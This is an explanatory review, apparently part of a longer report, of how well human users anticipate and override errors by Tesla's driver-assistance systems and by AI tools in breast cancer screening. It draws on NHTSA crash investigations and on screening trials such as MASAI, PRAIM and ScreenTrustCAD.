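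*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, compared how people supervised the two systems. The researchers counted people rather than mentions. Thirty-one people said they were more ready to take over with FSD Beta than with Autopilot because FSD Beta needed constant supervision. Forty-six described looking away from the road with Autopilot after it had proved reliable, while the researchers recorded no one describing this with FSD Beta. Twenty-one had driven hands-free with Autopilot and two with FSD Beta.

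Drivers described very different experiences with Full Self-Driving Beta and Autopilot. One counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip with Full Self-Driving Beta. Another had once gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. A third was using Autopilot on a familiar road and talking to a passenger when the car ran over a large block of polystyrene that neither had noticed in time.

In the two Autopilot stories, drivers describe their own complacency. But the driver who took over 43 times in 11 miles may have done so in many places where the car would have managed on its own, and so was not necessarily good at predicting its errors.

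The comparison has other weaknesses. The interviewees had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and Full Self-Driving Beta for eight, so they may have been more cautious with the Beta partly because it was newer to them. They used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where less happens. Tesla had also chosen many of the testers for their high safety scores, and had warned them by email that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". 47 people said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, because they no longer had to attend to steering and speed.

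If later versions of Full Self-Driving go wrong less often, drivers may come to treat it as these people treated Autopilot. One interviewee had already nodded off while using it on long, empty roads. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a police car at the scene of an earlier crash on Interstate 80 in California and seriously injured two officers. *Tesla driver says he was asleep on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. This is his own account, not the finding of an investigation.

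### Crashes with time to spare

The largest official review of crashes with a Level 2 system is NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024), staff examined 956 crashes and excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

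NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators had enough data to work this out.

| Time for which the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
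| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In 135 crashes for which the investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent either never steered or steered less than a second before impact. In one case, a Tesla at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child, and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

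An attentive driver could have seen a stopped bus and braked, as in any car, without predicting anything about Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that the drivers in these crashes were not sufficiently engaged in driving, even though they had passed the checks Tesla then used to ensure engagement. The investigation therefore suggests that most of these crashes involved inattention, and it provides little evidence about whether an attentive driver could have foreseen what Autopilot would miss.

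Still, foresight would have given an attentive driver more time. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 110 km/h. A system that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, must start about 5.1 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. Until then, the driver can't tell from the car's motion that the system has missed the lorry. If she brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she can start as late as about 2.2 seconds before and still stop in time. She therefore has a little under three seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it won't and get the brakes fully on. A driver who knew that the system was bad at detecting stationary vehicles could have used the whole ten seconds.

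The crash records also can't show whether a driver was looking elsewhere or saw the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it. On the Volvo test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Their pedal and steering data would look the same as data from someone reading messages. NHTSA seems to think both happened. Besides inattention, it found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do, and it argued that the name Autopilot encourages people to trust the system too much.

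### Crashes that attention alone would not have prevented

In two smaller groups of crashes in the same investigation, drivers needed to do something other than watch the road ahead. In 145 of these crashes, a car with Autopilot on lost its grip in slippery conditions, such as on a wet road, and left its lane. NHTSA says that this generally happened almost immediately once the system could no longer keep the car centred. By the time a driver could detect the error, it was usually too late to correct it. The driver would have had to judge beforehand that a wet road was a bad place to use Autopilot, as Tesla also advised. This kind of anticipation is fairly easy, since a driver can see that a road is wet, and it is the only one of the three abilities that would reliably have helped.

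In the other 111 crashes, the driver appears to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to. On these Teslas, a firm enough turn of the wheel cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering. These drivers had taken over without knowing it. Even a driver who fully understood the limits of Tesla's cameras could have crashed this way, by believing that the car was still steering. According to NHTSA, the other makers' systems that it tested suspended lane-centring when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

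In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million, to strengthen the driver warnings and make it clearer whether the system was on. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another to find out whether the remedy worked.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, dust and fog

The nine poor-visibility crashes come closer to testing whether drivers can foresee machine-vision errors. NHTSA began with four of them in October 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The analysis covers 3.2 million Teslas and is required before the agency can seek a recall, Chakraborty (2026) reports from Reuters in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. One of the nine crashes was fatal. Tesla has since changed the software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility, but by its own analysis the change might have made a difference in only three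 of the nine.

A driver can see glare and fog, but she can use them to anticipate a failure only if she knows that the cameras work poorly in such conditions. Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have told owners the opposite. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to the company in July, quotes Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which replied to someone who had said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. It also cites a company post saying that the system can drive in a whiteout. The agency asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

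In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the alert that tells drivers the system is working at reduced capability. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert's colour from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla may have done this because there were too many false alarms, but a silent alert is also easier to miss. NHTSA wants to know what evidence Tesla had for the change and how it affected whether drivers could recognise that they needed to intervene.

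The agency writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who doesn't realise that glare is impairing the cameras needs better information about the system, while one who doesn't realise that she is responsible needs to understand her role. Nine crashes are too few to show which problem is more common, and they exclude every driver who saw fog, switched the system off and avoided a crash.

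The agency asked Tesla for its own assessment of how well customers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility. It also asked how often the software that detects poor visibility is right and wrong, both when it reports poor visibility and when it does not. With those figures, one could calculate the software's hit rate and false-alarm rate and judge how far drivers can rely on it to warn them. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

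### The risk of judging from first reports

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot drove into a family's house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Someone who knew only that the car had been using Autopilot could easily have attributed the crash to a machine error that the driver failed to notice or to act on in time.

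The finding indicates that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, which led to the crash. The crash therefore shouldn't count as a vision error that the driver failed to foresee. The system may still have contributed, because a pedal record doesn't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. People can press it because they want to go faster, because they mean to brake, or because the car has just done something that startles them.

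The word "engaged" causes similar confusion in official records. For its inquiry into poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every relevant crash in which the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. This window sensibly includes cases in which the system shut off at the last moment, but it also includes those in which a driver spotted a problem, intervened ten seconds before the impact and then lost control. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA eventually set aside 81 of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes because they were unrelated to the system or it had not been fully on. Investigators could not classify another 131 with any confidence.

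The public often can't learn more about a crash than the first report contains. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla has redacted the reasons, so no outsider can say whether the software stopped for something that wasn't there, stopped because the driver had not responded to a warning, or whether there was another kind of fault. An awake driver could have ended the danger by driving on, so whether either car had one matters greatly to the question of whether users can anticipate failures.

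Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found another three deadly crashes in federal filings in November. Redactions again limit what the public can learn from them. For now, these cases raise the count of fatal crashes in which a system was reportedly on, but they do not help explain why the drivers failed to prevent them.

### What takeover files and crash files leave out

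Takeover records and crash records are biased in opposite directions, so neither gives a fair picture of a driver, even one who appears in both. Drivers look alert in takeover records because these include only occasions when someone intervened, and negligent in crash records because these include occasions when the intervention failed or never came.

Measuring how well drivers anticipate the system's errors requires knowing, for every stretch of assisted driving, whether the driver took over and whether the system would have failed if she hadn't.

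| | Driver takes over | Driver leaves the system on |
|---|---|---|
| System would have failed | In the takeover file, or in the crash file if she was too late | In the crash file if anyone reports it; in neither if luck prevents a crash |
| System would have coped | In the takeover file, where it looks like a needed takeover | In neither file |

The hit rate is the share of the upper row in which the driver takes over, and the false-alarm rate is the same share of the lower row. Neither file records which row a takeover belongs to, so one can't calculate either rate, even by combining the files. Suppose a group of drivers has 100 successful takeovers and one crash that happened because nobody intervened. The records would be identical whether the system would have failed in all 100 cases without a takeover or in only one. In the first scenario, the drivers caught 100 of 101 failures. In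 the second, they caught one of two and took over needlessly 99 times.

The lower right-hand cell, ordinary driving in which nothing happens, is by far the largest, and the false-alarm rate can't be estimated without it. Wang and Zhou partly filled it by sampling approaches from the same drives in which the assistance stayed on. They say they would need continuous recordings to calculate how many false alarms drivers raise per hour. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars cover each month with each system on and with none, which would at least allow the number of crashes to be compared with the distance driven.

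The crash file is also incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives automatic data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. The data may also fail to arrive if there is no mobile signal or the crash breaks the antenna. A driver who notices an error late but brakes hard enough to reduce a serious collision to a minor one is therefore less likely to be in the file than one who never brakes. Because many partly successful interventions are missing, the recorded crashes make drivers' responses look worse than they are.

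Carmakers could determine whether many of the doubtful takeovers were necessary. A system like Tesla's plans a path before the car follows it, so the plan at the moment the driver stepped in would show whether the car was about to stop, steer round the obstacle or drive into it. Engineers could also simulate the scene without the driver's intervention, although they would have to guess how other people on the road would have reacted. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the planned path in its poor-visibility crashes. The same information for a random sample of takeovers would show how many were necessary.

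## Results from screening programmes and clinics

Unlike takeover logs, breast screening records can partly show which interventions were needed, because a biopsy or later diagnosis often reveals whether the machine or the radiologist was right. The records cover hundreds of thousands of women, and the radiologists who read their scans could accept or reject the machine's findings as part of their ordinary work.

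### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

First-generation computer-aided detection (CAD) became routine in the United States despite little evidence that it helped. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared mammograms that radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

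| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers caught by radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

CAD found more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but it did not find more invasive ones. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an earlier American study with a similar pattern. After clinics introduced CAD, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34 per cent, which could be due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Lång and colleagues add that CAD increased false positives and costs.

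Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic estimate, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A mark on something the radiologist had not already noticed would therefore be correct at most about once in 2,000 times, or 0.05 per cent. Even by Abbey and colleagues' high estimate of the value of detecting a cancer, recalling a woman is justified only if her chance of cancer is at least about 0.6 per cent. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly every such mark and still recognise the rare correct one, which takes much the same skill as finding the cancer unaided.

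The last row of the table covers 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught fewer cancers with CAD, perhaps because they trusted the areas it had left unmarked, as readers seem to do in planted-error experiments. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the two conditions.

### A trial that sorted the mammograms first

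Newer systems are accurate enough for programmes to use them to set how many radiologists read a mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 or more, they first looked at the mammogram without marks and could then see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

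Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 338 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI. The AI group required 44 per cent fewer readings and did not have significantly more false positives. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final results, which cover interval cancers, those found after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

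Those rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

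The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI-supported mammogram reading works, but it does not show that radiologists know when the AI is wrong. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues shows how much of the sorting the AI did before a radiologist looked at the mammograms.

| AI's risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
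| 10, outside the highest-risk group | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| Highest-risk group | 490 | 136 | 278 |

Only 7 per cent of the mammograms were read by two radiologists, but those contained 85 per cent of the cancers found. Radiologists who could not tell when the AI was wrong could still have done well under this arrangement, because it directed their effort to the women most likely to have cancer. The table may overstate the AI's performance, because it counts only the cancers that somebody found, and a radiologist who sees a low score, such as 2, may search less thoroughly and miss one.

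The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, and expected them to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high ones. This was reasonable, since radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues caught more cancers and raised more false alarms when cancer was common. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. But missing a cancer because of a wrongly low score doesn't change the false-positive rate. The later figures for interval cancers show that any such misses did not outweigh the AI's benefits, but they don't show how many there were.

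The radiologists often overruled the AI, even though their instructions for the highest-risk group were to recall every woman except obvious false positives. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in that group and found cancer in 136. If very few of the other 301 had cancer, the radiologists were good at recognising the AI's false alarms, but the interim analysis was done too early to establish this.

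### What German radiologists did with alerts and "normal" tags

The German PRAIM study recorded such decisions more fully. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites, who chose for each mammogram whether to use software from the company Vara. Two radiologists read every mammogram. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman.

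The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it among the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, an alert called the safety net prompted her to look again at a marked area. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the mammograms with the software. Of these mammograms, 3,959 were suspicious enough to qualify for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times.

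| | Safety-net alerts | "Normal" tags |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with the alert or tag | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Sent for further discussion | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

The 204 cancers are a clear benefit, since a radiologist had judged each of those mammograms normal before the alert appeared. But these radiologists were recognising their own errors with the machine's help. Whether they could recognise the machine's errors has to be judged from the 1,156 alerts they rejected, and Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of those alerts were for women with cancer. That number could change the judgement substantially, so the next table shows the radiologists' hit and false-alarm rates for different numbers of cancers among the rejected alerts, assuming that the accepted alerts contained no cancers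 beyond the 204.

| Cancers among the rejected alerts | False alerts rejected (hit rate) | Correct alerts rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| 58 | 56% | 22% |
| 116 | 54% | 36% |
| 219 | 52% | 52% |

In the top row, the radiologists never reject a correct alert. In the bottom row, cancer is as common among the alerts they reject as among those they accept, so their choices are no better than chance. The truth probably lies between these two cases, and two or three years of follow-up should narrow the range.

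Many radiologists who suspected cancer in a case tagged "normal" did not know about the tag. For more than half the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other could not see the tag. The 8,032 discussions therefore include an unknown number in which the radiologist who suspected cancer did not know she was disagreeing with the software.

The AI also scored the mammograms of women in the control group, where neither radiologist filed a report with the software. Radiologists in that group sent 5.1 per cent of the "normal" mammograms for discussion, almost the same as the 5.2 per cent in the AI group. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 "normal" mammograms, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists worse at catching the cancers that the AI missed. But the numbers are very small, and the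 radiologists had chosen which mammograms to read with the software.

Recalling 1,905 women to find 20 cancers may have been worthwhile. There were about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, so the recalls were justified if detecting a cancer is worth more than 94 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. Abbey and colleagues' main estimate of this ratio was 162, though their lowest was 66.

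### Whose accuracy improved the results

Overall, radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures include a large statistical correction, without which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction was needed because some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms with the software and switched to their usual program for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial such as MASAI does not need this correction.

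They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Detection would have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, rather than 17.6 per cent, and the recall rate would have been 15 per cent lower, rather than 2.5 per cent. The radiologists who read these mammograms, more than half of the total, thus found very few extra cancers and made most of the needless recalls that the software could have avoided. The calculation can't include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

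A machine that is better than a single reader can improve the joint result even if the reader does not know its weaknesses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone detected 54 per cent of the cancers, compared with 44 per cent for the first human reader, and correctly cleared almost as many healthy women as the reader did. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. They noticed the shift by monitoring results across many cases, and a radiologist reading one mammogram at a time could easily have missed it.

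Other people also catch errors that the first reader lets through. Of the 1,077 safety-net alerts that a PRAIM radiologist accepted, the consensus conference rejected about half. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) expect people to notice when an AI's output does not fit the clinical context. They also warn that tiredness and staff shortages may increase automation bias. Results for a whole programme can't show how often an individual radiologist notices these mismatches, because colleagues' corrections also improve the results.

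### When only the machine is suspicious

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, shows how radiologists treat mammograms flagged by an AI compared with those flagged by a colleague. Two radiologists and an AI each examined the mammograms of 54,991 women, and radiologists then discussed those that any of the three had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the outcome for each combination of readers who flagged a mammogram.

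| Flagged by | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by a colleague. Yet about 1 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI were found to have cancer, compared with about 0.5 per cent of those flagged only by a colleague. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, only one in 40 of the women recalled had cancer. The radiologists seem to have given too little weight to the AI's assessments, both when it flagged a woman and when it didn't.

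A possible, more favourable explanation is that the radiologists picked out the few AI flags that looked like real cancers and correctly dismissed the other 95 per cent. That would account for the high cancer rate among the women they recalled, and recalling more women would have found few more cancers. As with the rejected alerts in PRAIM, only the later health of the women they did not recall can show which explanation is right.

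### Errors that take years to appear

Further tests expose a needless recall within weeks, but a wrongly rejected alert may not come to light for years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports an arbitration study in which pairs of readers overruled the AI on 93 mammograms that it had correctly flagged. Screening at the time had found only 13 of these cancers, so a count of the readers' mistakes made then would have missed the other 80. Of those, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next screening round.

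Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the right place. A reader who saw nothing wrong at the marked spot had good reason to reject the flag. But in 24 cases the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87 per cent of the 93 cases, compared with 48 per cent of all the AI cases they arbitrated, so they could feel strongly that the AI was wrong and still be mistaken. In a smaller reader study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers similarly dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged.

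Follow-up can also show that a suspicion was better founded than it seemed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Radiologists had noticed and discussed something in 26 per cent of these cases, compared with about 10 per cent of mammograms normally. They had investigated 13.5 per cent of the cases further without finding cancer. Some of those women would have counted as false alarms until their cancer was diagnosed, although what the radiologists first noticed was not necessarily that cancer.

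Errors that the reader and the machine share are the hardest to discover, because no disagreement prompts anyone to look again. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on 18 cancers that screening missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had marked the cancer in only three. In the other 15 it had given a low score or pointed to a different part of the breast, so an override log would show nothing unusual for most such cases. The cancers were found a median of 239 days later, half of them through MRI scans that the women were having because of their high risk.

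Estimates of how many cancers readers catch depend heavily on how long researchers follow patients after screening. Unaided readers caught 87 per cent in the American comparison, with one year of follow-up, and 74 per cent in MASAI, with about two. The first readers in the British evaluation caught 44 per cent over 39 months. The programmes differ in other ways, and longer follow-up also adds cancers that were not yet visible at screening. Even so, a hospital that checks its radiologists' overrides after six months will overestimate how well both the radiologists and the machine perform.

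### Whether the skill fades

When the machine misses a cancer, the radiologist must find it unaided, and she may lose some of that ability if she grows used to having help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

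A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without detection software before and after the software became part of their routine. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of about a fifth. If this fall reflects a decline in the doctors' skill, they would probably also miss more of the adenomas that the software fails to mark.

The 2025 study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall in detection. Once a clinic has the software, doctors may reserve it for the patients they consider most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the patients examined without it. Detection rates also vary widely with the patients and the clinic. Without software, the rate was 40.4 per cent in one randomised trial and 20.3 per cent in another, a gap more than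 three times as large as the fall in the 2025 study. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal for further research and says it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Even if the fall is real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may be so used to prompts that they search less carefully without them, and could recover as soon as they notice. A reminder might then be enough, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. The study also leaves open whether doctors became worse at rejecting false marks. They might even improve at that, since every false mark is a chance to practise.

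Mammography offers a weak counterexample. The 107 American radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) used it for a median of 93 per cent of their mammograms, yet they caught 89.6 per cent of cancers without it, slightly more than the average for all unaided readings. However, some of their unaided readings may date from before they had CAD, and the old software was wrong so often that they could never have relied on it as heavily as on a modern system.

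PRAIM's two features may affect practice in opposite ways. Radiologists must read a mammogram unaided before the safety net can alert them, so they keep searching for cancers themselves. The "normal" tag is visible before they open the image, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues collected their data while the radiologists were still getting used to the software, and think its effect on them may change.

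## Ways of intervening and how they have performed

A user who doubts a machine can respond in several ways, which differ in how much she has to foresee.

| Way of intervening | What the user has to foresee | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding some conditions | Which kinds of case the machine handles badly | Drivers and radiologists |
| Rechecking or overriding single answers | Which answers are probably wrong | Mostly radiologists |
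| Judging the image before seeing the machine's answer | Nothing | Radiologists |
| Responding to a warning or a low confidence score | Nothing, but she must know how far to trust the warning | Radiologists, and drivers if false alarms are rare |
| Combining her confidence with the machine's by formula | Nothing, but she must know how sure she is of her own answer | Radiologists |

### Avoiding conditions where the machine tends to fail

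A driver who switches the system off in fog only needs to know that it works poorly in fog, which she can learn from a manual or another owner. She doesn't have to guess which lorry it will miss, and she doesn't need quick reactions because she acts before anything has gone wrong.

Many drivers report avoiding automation in some situations. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Nordhoff counted the reasons Tesla users gave for the system being switched off, either by the driver or by the car. Merging lanes and slip roads came up 87 times, heavy traffic 80, bad weather or poor visibility 75 and junctions 62. One driver described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic without knowing how the car would accelerate, and said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". These accounts show which situations drivers avoid, but not whether avoiding them prevents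 crashes.

The benefit of taking over in risky conditions depends on how strongly failures cluster in them. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 2,000 stretches of road, and 200 of the stretches are foggy. If ten of the failures happen in fog, a driver who takes over in fog uses the system on a tenth fewer stretches and avoids half its failures. If only two happen in fog, she avoids a tenth of the failures, the same share she would avoid on average by switching the system off on 200 stretches chosen at random. She then loses some convenience for little benefit, and can be in more danger if she drives worse in fog than the supervised system does.

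Only some of the failures of object detectors fit a recognisable pattern. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the cars that two detectors had missed in driving images. They checked for four likely causes: the car was largely hidden, cut off by the edge of the image, at least 50 metres away or no more than 25 pixels high. For both detectors, more than 28 per cent of the missed cars fitted none of these descriptions. The detectors also missed different cars in the same images, so a driver's experience with one system may mislead her about another.

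Even bad weather can be a poor guide to when a detector will fail. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), YOLOv8, a widely used detector, found 66.1 per cent of the people in images with rain, snow or fog and 64.3 per cent of those in ordinary photographs. The two sets contained different pictures, and the people in the bad-weather set may have been easier to see for other reasons. Still, a user can't assume that a scene she finds difficult will be unusually difficult for the machine. She needs her own system's failure rates in each condition, which manufacturers rarely publish.

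A radiologist can use the same strategy by reading images from some groups of patients without the software. Women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips might be one such group. However, the evidence comes only from cancers that screening had missed, and the software may do much better across all women in this group.

### Rechecking suspected answers

Rechecking requires the user to suspect particular answers, but her suspicions can be less reliable than overriding requires. In the earlier worked example, the same suspicions led to more errors when the user overrode the machine and fewer when she rechecked its answers. If her suspicions are no better than chance, rechecking helps only if the second method is more accurate than the machine.

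Specialists may seldom ask for a recheck. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an AI that their employer was considering. The radiologists could say for each finding that they would want a colleague's opinion, and did so for about 1 per cent of findings. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 9 to 11 per cent, so even if every request concerned a disagreement, the requests covered only about a tenth of the disagreements. No colleague gave an opinion, so the study can't show how many errors a recheck would have corrected.

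Rechecking rarely suits drivers, who have no time for a second opinion.

### Judging the image before seeing the machine's answer

A radiologist who reads the image first doesn't need to foresee the machine's errors, because she can look again wherever she and the machine disagree. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree on 140. The machine will be wrong in 45 of these and she will be wrong in the other 95. If she suspects the machine whenever they disagree, she will suspect 90 per cent of its errors (her hit rate) and 10 per cent of its correct answers (her false-alarm rate). These rates are much better than those of the user in the worked example, but she should still not override the machine every time they disagree, because it will usually be right.

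Fogliato and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test the effect of this order. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's scores together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the scores, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, a red triangle marked every finding that the AI scored at 60 per cent or more.

The triangle made it possible to measure anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A finding scored at 61 per cent is hardly more likely to be present than one scored at 59, so any jump in how often radiologists reported a finding at 60, where the triangle appears, is probably due to the triangle. The share who reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's scores at once and by 11 among those who answered first. The difference came mostly from findings that did not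 need immediate treatment. When the AI marked a critical finding, the two groups reported it almost equally often, at 67 and 65 per cent.

Less anchoring did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, their accuracy was as follows.

| | Saw the AI's answer at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

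By these figures, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. This AI was wrong in about 6 per cent of all findings. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people, and a wrongly accepted AI answer may do more harm than a wrongly rejected one, so the calculation doesn't settle which order is safer.

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and these made up about one in 20 of the answers that differed from the AI's. They were right on 90 per cent of findings, compared with 94 per cent for the AI alone. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. By contrast, the radiologists in the German screening study accepted almost half of the safety-net alerts. A rare alert about one suspicious area may be easier to take seriously than a list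 of 33 scores for every image.

Answering first did not take extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individuals varied from about one minute to more than six. Fogliato and colleagues had expected a delay, and cite experiments in which other ways of making people think before relying on an AI took longer.

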